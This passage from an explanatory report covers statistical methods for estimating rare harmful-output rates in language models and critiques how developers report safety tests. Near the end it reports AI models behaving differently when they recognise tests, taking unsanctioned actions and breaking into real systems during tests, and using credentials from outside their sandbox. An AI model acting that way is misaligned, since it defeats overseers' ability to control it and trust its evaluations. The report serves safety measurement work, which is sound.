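| Plain instructions | 2 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Instructions inside a story | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |

The true elicitation probability is still one in 10,000, but most of it now comes from stories, which the variant rarely writes. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the variant has a 90% chance of containing no stories. In that case, the estimate is about two in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, with a three-sigma interval of 1.8 to 2.2 in 100,000. If the sample contains one story, the estimate is 82 in 100,000, eight times the true value. The interval has a nominal confidence of 99.7%, but it contains the true value only when at least one story appears, which happens about 10% of the time.

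The observed weights don't reveal this problem. A common check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 500 harmful outputs with equal weights it is 500, which looks excellent, but it falls to about one as soon as the sample includes a story.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

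variance of Z = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the variant's outputs that are harmful, and D measures how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the two models. D is zero if the variant makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor, as in the first example. In the example with stories, D is about 3,200, and the true standard deviation of Z is 400 times the estimate from a sample without stories. Estimating D from the sample doesn't help, because the sample is most likely to miss the outputs that contribute most to D. In the paper's words, the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

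Importance sampling can still work for very rare events if the variant covers them well. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, they made each estimate from 128 samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, which counting would have missed, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. But they chose events whose probabilities could be checked, such as the appearance of a particular token, and harmful answers can take many more forms.

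### A lower limit from Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality is of little use for yes/no counts, where the exact limit is better. It is useful for weighted estimates, because it needs no information about how the weights are distributed. Z is never negative and its mean is p, so for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Z ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, Z is below p/δ, so p is above δZ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the elicitation probability p is at least a twentieth of the estimate Z. An estimate of one in 10,000 gives a lower limit of one in 200,000.

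This limit holds even when the three-sigma interval fails. In the example with stories, the limit is too high only if the 1,000 outputs contain three or more stories, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening.

A tester can reduce the factor of 20 between the estimate and its lower limit by splitting the sample into independent runs. Suppose there are five runs of 200 outputs, each giving its own estimate. By Markov's inequality, each estimate has a chance of at most c of reaching p/c, so the chance that all five do is at most c⁵. Setting c to 0.549 makes this 5%, so with 95% confidence, p is at least 0.549 times the lowest of the five estimates. In the first example, where the weights are equal, this raises the lower limit from one in 200,000 to about one in 20,000. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance.

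The same limit applies to a harm rate over many prompts. If the tester draws the prompts at random and averages the estimates for each prompt, the average is also unbiased and never negative.

### What an upper limit would need

Markov's inequality gives no upper limit on p, the probability of a severe harmful output. An unbiased estimate can be close to zero in nearly every run and very large in the rest, so a low estimate doesn't rule out a high p.

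To get an upper limit, a tester needs a cap on the weights of all harmful outputs, including those that never appeared. Suppose t(x) is at most M × v(x) for every harmful output x. Summing both sides over these outputs shows that the real model's probability of harm is at most M times the variant's. The tester can put an exact binomial limit on the variant's probability by counting its harmful outputs. If M were one in 1,000, the real model's probability would be at most one in 1,000 even if the variant always answered harmfully. But no one can confirm M by checking every harmful output that a model could write.

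Testers can cap the weights by taking some outputs from the real model. If each output has a 10% chance of coming from the real model, the combined procedure produces any output at least a tenth as often as the real model does, so no weight can exceed 10. This cap steadies the estimate but is too high to give a good upper limit. If a form of harm never appears in n outputs, its probability could still be about 3/n in the combined procedure and up to about 30/n in the real model. Direct sampling gives every output a weight of 1, so only a cap below 1 would improve on the rule of three.

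### Lower bounds without sampling error

The Markov limit can be wrong in up to 5% of tests. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound that doesn't depend on chance. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Their program searches the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm, calculates the exact probability of each harmful answer it finds, and adds these probabilities. The total can't exceed the elicitation probability, because any harmful answers the search missed could only increase the total. If a partial answer is already harmful, the program counts every continuation as harmful.

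In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the best ways to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The highest lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in a million. Direct sampling with the same settings and budget produced no harmful answers, which gave an exact upper limit of 10%. The upper limit is about 75,000 times the lower bound, mostly because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen short answers. The lower bound can also be too small to matter. For one request to Phi-4, some bounds were below one in 10³⁰.

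As with any method, the quality of the bound also depends on the judge. Three of the four experiments used a crude test that counted an answer as harmful if it contained a term from a short list.

In principle, the same calculation gives an upper bound. If the harmless answers found have a total probability of 99%, the elicitation probability is at most 1%. Standard refusals might be enough to reach 99%, because some models repeat the same few sentences. A bound of one in a million would require finding harmless answers with a total probability of 99.9999%, and each long answer adds very little. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only about three in 100,000.

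### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Another approach is to measure harm where it is common and extend the trend to the real model. Pernice and Aranguri sample from blends of a model and a less safe variant, increasing the real model's share from one blend to the next. They found that once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as that share rises. If the compliance rate is 10% at a 60% share, 1% at 70%, and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line gives 0.001% for the real model.

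They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench prompts that the model never complied with in 100 tries. The task was to separate the prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries from those that drew none. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it also beat importance sampling. However, their importance sampling used the variant without tuning it, while Angell and colleagues tune theirs to reduce the variance of the estimate.

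The score measures how well a method ranks prompts, and a method can rank them well even if all its estimates are ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line they observed in their experiments may not hold elsewhere. An extrapolated rate isn't an unbiased estimate, so the Markov limit doesn't apply to it either.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting is an older technique from engineering, where it serves to estimate the probability that a structure will fail. The tester replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones, each of which includes the next. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly severe events and Fₘ is the one of interest, then

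P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

A tester can split an event with a probability of one in 10,000 into four steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and measure each step with a few hundred samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system, RareTrap, measured how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. It also measured extreme repetition on the ten open-weight models, but it did not measure harmful content on any model.

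Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort illustrates the steps. The event of interest was an answer of at least 6,000 tokens.

1. RareTrap sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens.
2. It kept the 100 prompts behind those answers and made 900 more by repeatedly changing them slightly, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 492 tokens. The longest tenth of the answers in this new set had at least 1,022 tokens.
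3. It repeated the process from those 100 prompts, and the threshold rose to 2,243 tokens.
4. In the final set of 1,000, 233 answers reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.023%, from 3,700 answers. Direct sampling with that many answers would have found 0.9 such cases on average. The standard error would be about 17% of the estimate if the answers within each set were independent, but it is probably larger because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

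With a threshold of 20,000 tokens, the estimated probability of a long answer was 0.034% for Sonnet 4.6 at high effort and 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, not for predicting deployment rates. A program selected the prompts, each a string of 40 tokens, by turning random numbers into text using another model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Some estimates changed greatly when a different model supplied the vocabulary. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token answer fell from 55% to 0.9%.

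RareTrap's average estimates agreed with direct counts in all four cases where the researchers compared them. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover. RareTrap picks its thresholds from the same answers it uses for the estimate. This introduces a small bias, so the Markov limit doesn't strictly apply.

### Why splitting is harder for harm

Splitting works well for answer length because an answer has to pass 1,000 tokens on the way to 6,000. Severity scores often lack intermediate steps. If a model refuses 99% of the time and every refusal scores 0, the top tenth of scores starts at 0, so the first threshold is one that refusals also meet. The tester needs a score that measures how close each refusal was to compliance.

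In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces harmful answers by resampling its answers while it is still writing them. They start many answers at once with equal weights and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the partial answers by the model's internal activations, and later by their severity scores. They copy answers in groups that have few and remove some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. The paper proves that this estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, so the Markov lower limit applies to it.

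They compared the method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, giving each 1,024 samples per run and averaging over five runs:

| Type of harmful request | Direct count, 10,000 samples | Liu and colleagues | Method of Angell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

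The new method came closer each time, but these harms are common enough to measure without it. Its effective sample size was between 1.6 and 6 harmful answers. Taking 1,024 direct samples would have yielded about 27, 39 and 3 harmful answers, all with equal weight, so counting would have done better by that measure. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as counting for a much rarer event, toxic stories from a tiny model, which occurred at a rate of about one in 80,000.

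The method also has an advantage if the definition of harm changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, their estimates stayed close to the direct count in most versions. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method fell to less than half the direct count, because its less safe variant had been tuned to produce only the most toxic stories. A developer who broadens a harm policy would have to run importance sampling again.

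### Rare prompts instead of rare answers

The earliest work on this problem for language models looked for rare prompts instead of rare answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often a random prompt makes a model produce one particular token, given that the model always picks its most probable next token. Their importance sampling draws more of the prompts that bring the model close to picking that token, then weights them as before.

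Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any such prompt. It splits the model's final scores for each sampled prompt into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. In their results for a two-layer model, both versions of importance sampling had a lower average error than this method.

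Methods that don't require an example of the failure would be valuable if they worked, because a model might fail only on prompts that no red team can find. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on one prompt in 100, the estimate is one in 10⁴⁰. The calculation resembles splitting, except that it assumes the features are independent instead of measuring each conditional probability. If the features tend to occur together, the true probability could be higher by many orders of magnitude. The organisation says its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

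### What access each method needs

Most of these methods require more access than an outside tester has. Importance sampling, for example, uses the probability of every token and a less safe variant of the same model, but a public interface usually returns only text.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Limit it can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Harm on one prompt | Model weights | Lower, from Markov's inequality |
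| Splitting partial answers (Liu and colleagues) | Harm on one prompt | Internal activations and control over partial answers | Lower, from Markov's inequality |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Harm on one prompt | Token probabilities and internal activations | Lower, with certainty |
| Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Harm on one prompt | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant | None |
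| Input sampling (Wu and Hilton) | One token over random prompts | Token scores and gradients | None reported |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Long or repetitive answers over artificial prompts | Text only | None reported |

Developers have all of this access to their own models, so they could use any of these methods before a release. The published tests on harmful requests described here used open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Of the studies described here, only RareTrap tested frontier models, and it measured the length of the two models' answers.

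## Reporting a rate or a clean result

Most people who rely on a safety test see only the sentence or two that the developer publishes about it. If a developer reports no severe outputs in 10,000 prompts, a reader who knows the rule of three will conclude that the harm rate is below 0.03%. The details can change that figure a great deal, as in this invented report of such a test:

| What to report | Example |
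|---|---|
| What counts as severe | A score of 0.75 or more from the judge model, confirmed by a human reader |
| System tested | The model as released, with its usual safeguards |
| Severe outputs | 0 |
| Number of trials | 10,000 outputs, one per prompt |
| Trial unit | The template: 400 templates with 25 prompts each |
| Prompt source | Written by a red team |
| Judge error | The judge caught 61 of 70 known severe outputs |
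| Upper limit | 1.2% (exact binomial, one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Assumptions | Templates are independent, the judge is as accurate on this model as it was in calibration, and the model behaves the same when it suspects a test |

Treating each template as one trial gives an upper limit of 0.92% at 97.5% confidence. Dividing that by 77%, the lower limit on the judge's sensitivity, gives 1.2%, which is 40 times the reader's limit. A reader needs to know the trial unit for the first step and the judge's record for the second.

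The counts matter just as much when the test does find severe outputs. A reported rate of 0.2% could mean one severe output in 500 or 200 in 100,000. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1% in the first case and from 0.17% to 0.23% in the second. Readers who have the counts can also compute a limit at any confidence level.

A report should name the exact system tested, because one model can come in several versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A harm rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

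### How far a clean result should change a belief

A confidence limit shows which harm rates a clean result makes implausible, but not how much the result should increase readers' trust in the model. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing firm, uses likelihood ratios to calculate that increase.

Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1%, which is too high, or 0.05%, which is acceptable. A test of 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, comes out clean with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%, at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which is 0.77. In general, for a high rate p₁, an acceptable rate p₀ and n prompts, it is

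Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test that the model has the higher rate are the odds before the test multiplied by Λ. Here Λ is 0.77, so a probability of 50% before the test becomes 43.5% after it. This is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be none.

The result is weak mainly because the test is small, not because the two rates are close. Even if the alternative were a model that never produces severe outputs, the ratio would be 0.59, and the reader would move from 50% to 37%.

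The next table gives the ratios for other rates, still with 520 prompts. A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate and a ratio above 1 favours the higher one.

| Rates compared | No severe outputs | One severe output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The right-hand column is about twice the middle one because a severe output is twice as likely at the higher rate. As harm gets rarer, the ratio for a clean test approaches 1, so a clean test provides almost no evidence about which rate the model has. The ratio for a single failure approaches 2, so one failure roughly doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate.

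The two results are equally strong evidence when their ratios are reciprocals, which happens when the ratio for the clean result is 1/√2, or about 0.71. When a rate is compared with half that rate, this occurs at a rate of about (ln 2)/n, where n is the number of prompts. That is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Kaur concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence above this rate.

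When the higher rate is 1%, Kaur puts the clean result at 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, measured by the logarithms of the ratios. This is correct but easy to misread, because one failure is also evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce an average of 5.2 severe outputs in 520. A failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence than a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

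A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the output at all, which no clean test can settle.

How small the ratio has to be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model's rate is 1% and a safe model's is 0.5%. It takes 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are 100 times lower.

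Kaur also works out where clean results stop being useful. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean test can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of using larger benchmarks.

Unlike a confidence limit, these calculations require starting odds. A developer that assumes its model is probably safe will need less data to justify a release. That is a good reason to publish the counts along with the conclusion, so that a more sceptical reader can redo the calculation with different odds.

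### When the trial is a whole campaign

Skilled attackers adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run only one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or a fresh random seed.

One failed attack campaign can provide as much evidence that a model is acceptable as thousands of clean responses to fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for unsafe versus acceptable. If unsafe models produce severe outputs on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed test needs about 4,400 clean responses to match that ratio. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of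 only 0.67. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a clean result is strong evidence.

To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model they know can produce the harmful output. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never publish the success rate. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

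### Bounding one model and comparing two

Showing that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one requires more testing than bounding one model's rate at 1%, which takes 299 clean outputs. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Comparing two models takes more data because both counts vary by chance. With 299 outputs each, the models would produce about 3 and 1.5 severe outputs on average, and the better model would often produce at least as many as the worse one. With 3,679 each, they would produce about 37 and 18. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 7.4, so the expected gap is 2.5 standard deviations.

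Part of the contrast arises because the smaller test is held to a lower standard, since a model with a rate of 0.5% would usually fail it. For such a model to pass 80% of the time, a tester needs about 1,950 outputs and has to allow up to 12 severe ones. This sample is still only about a quarter of the 7,358 prompts that the comparison takes.

### Kaur's audit of test suites and company documents

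Kaur applied these standards to eight widely used test suites. At a harm rate of 1%, none had an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. The chance was 18.7% for HarmBench's 400 prompts, 22.6% for AdvBench's 520 and 59.3% for the largest suite, SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had at least an 80% chance. A suite large enough to bound one model's harm rate at 1% can therefore be much too small to compare the rates of two models.

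Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, so the suites differ only in size in these calculations. Two of the eight don't measure harmful outputs. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges this but keeps them because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim.

The prompts also differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with one another and 0.055 with the real queries. Kaur admits that the collection samples ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that would allow a check.

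Kaur also reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result gave exact counts of both events and trials for a yes/no harm rate, presumably the four in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 model card. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls this review preliminary.

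The proposed remedy is a template with 22 fields, to be filled in for each model and each category of harm. It covers the counts, the trial unit, the number of outputs per prompt, the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim the design supports. It also includes two upper limits, an exact one computed from the raw counts and another that models the dependence between related prompts. It has no field for the judge's error rates, which is a serious gap for rare harms.

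Kaur says developers already hold the data the template needs. That seems optimistic for fields such as the success rate against acceptable models, but developers can easily add the counts and the exact limit.

Kaur lists other limits of the analysis. The mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983, and the power figures would change with other assumed harm rates. An adaptive method would move the boundary for useful clean results if the testing it required grew more slowly than 1/p as the harm rate p fell. APIsec also has a commercial interest in security testing, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

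### What developers published in 2026

The documents from 2026 vary in quality. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example in one respect, because it gives the number of scenarios, attempts and successes in its test of planted instructions, so a reader can compute a rate per attempt or per scenario.

The same card's error bars are less helpful. It reports a harmless-response rate of 99.90%, plus or minus 0.15%, for child-safety requests. If that is an ordinary 95% margin based on the normal curve, the test covered between 1,700 and 1,900 responses, about two of them harmful. The exact 95% interval for two harmful responses in 1,900 runs from 0.01% to 0.38%, while the published margin stops at 0.25%. The harmful rate could therefore be nearly four times the reported 0.10%.

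Some results for Claude Mythos 5.2 come with counts, which let readers calculate the uncertainty that a percentage alone would hide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the model's system card, in which 13 of 16 participants (81%) in one biology exercise said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a second exercise. The exact 95% interval for 13 of 16 is 54% to 96%, so the difference between the exercises could easily be chance.

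Other results in the card are harder to interpret. The card reports that awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts. This figure and others like it count only transcripts that a judge scored 6 or higher out of 10. cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave it unclear how common this awareness was.

OpenAI's system cards often give the share of acceptable outputs instead of the harm rate. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 uses a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of outputs that don't break the relevant policy. When scores are close to 1, a small rise can mean a large proportional drop in the harm rate. For example, a rise from 0.990 to 0.995 halves it.

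In an overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. "Significantly" can simply mean "a lot", but in statistics it means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which requires counts for both models. A week after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An upper limit on the failure rate beside each clean result would have shown how much reliability the result did establish.

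Reports of real incidents sometimes give better figures than system cards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the test in which it attacked real people. The rate is 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%. The report also states that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the general release.

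The denominator of a reported rate can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

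Three in 141,000 is about two in 100,000, and four in 481 million is about eight in a billion. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts with no sign of internet access. The first rate is closer to what a reader wants to know, but neither is a sound estimate, because the transcripts were far from independent trials. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet.

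### Comparing Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5

Developers often publish rates to show that a new model is safer than an old one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of whether models misuse a weakness in their sandbox, the isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

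Whether these differences could be due to chance depends on the number of scenarios. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that each model faced 1,000 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

and the three-sigma interval is the observed difference plus or minus three of these.

| Mythos 5.2 compared with | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | Three-sigma interval |
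|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 | −2.2 to 2.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 35.9 | 1.64 | 31.0 to 40.8 |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is 22 standard errors. It would still be about seven with only 100 scenarios per model, so the assumed number of scenarios hardly matters for this comparison. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is a quarter of a standard error, too small to tell which model has the lower rate. A true difference of 0.2 points would equal three standard errors only with about 139,000 scenarios per model. Even then, the observed difference would fall short of three standard errors about half the time.

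If the models faced the same scenarios, the developer can make the comparison more precise by publishing how many failures the models shared. Suppose Mythos 5.2 failed in 31 scenarios, Opus 5.5 failed in 33, and both failed in 25 of the same ones. Only the 14 scenarios where just one model failed, six for Mythos 5.2 and eight for Opus 5.5, help show which model is better. Accounting for the overlap reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.79 to 0.37 percentage points, which is still too large to tell which model is better.

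The definition of failure can affect a reported rate more than sampling error does. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe what appears to be the same test in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They deliberately placed something helpful for the model's task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often. The reported rate could therefore be about 3% or about 30%, depending on which event the developer counts.

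A gap of 22 standard errors also does not explain why the rate fell. It may have fallen because Mythos 5.2 behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests.

The three-sigma comparison works here because even the lower rates would give about 30 failures each. For rarer harms, an exact comparison is safer. If two models have the same harm rate and produce equal numbers of outputs, each severe output is equally likely to come from either. If there are five severe outputs, the chance that all come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. A developer who reports none for its new model and five for the old one has weak evidence of an improvement. With none from the new model, the old one would need to produce at least ten to reach the three-sigma rule's 0.27% level.
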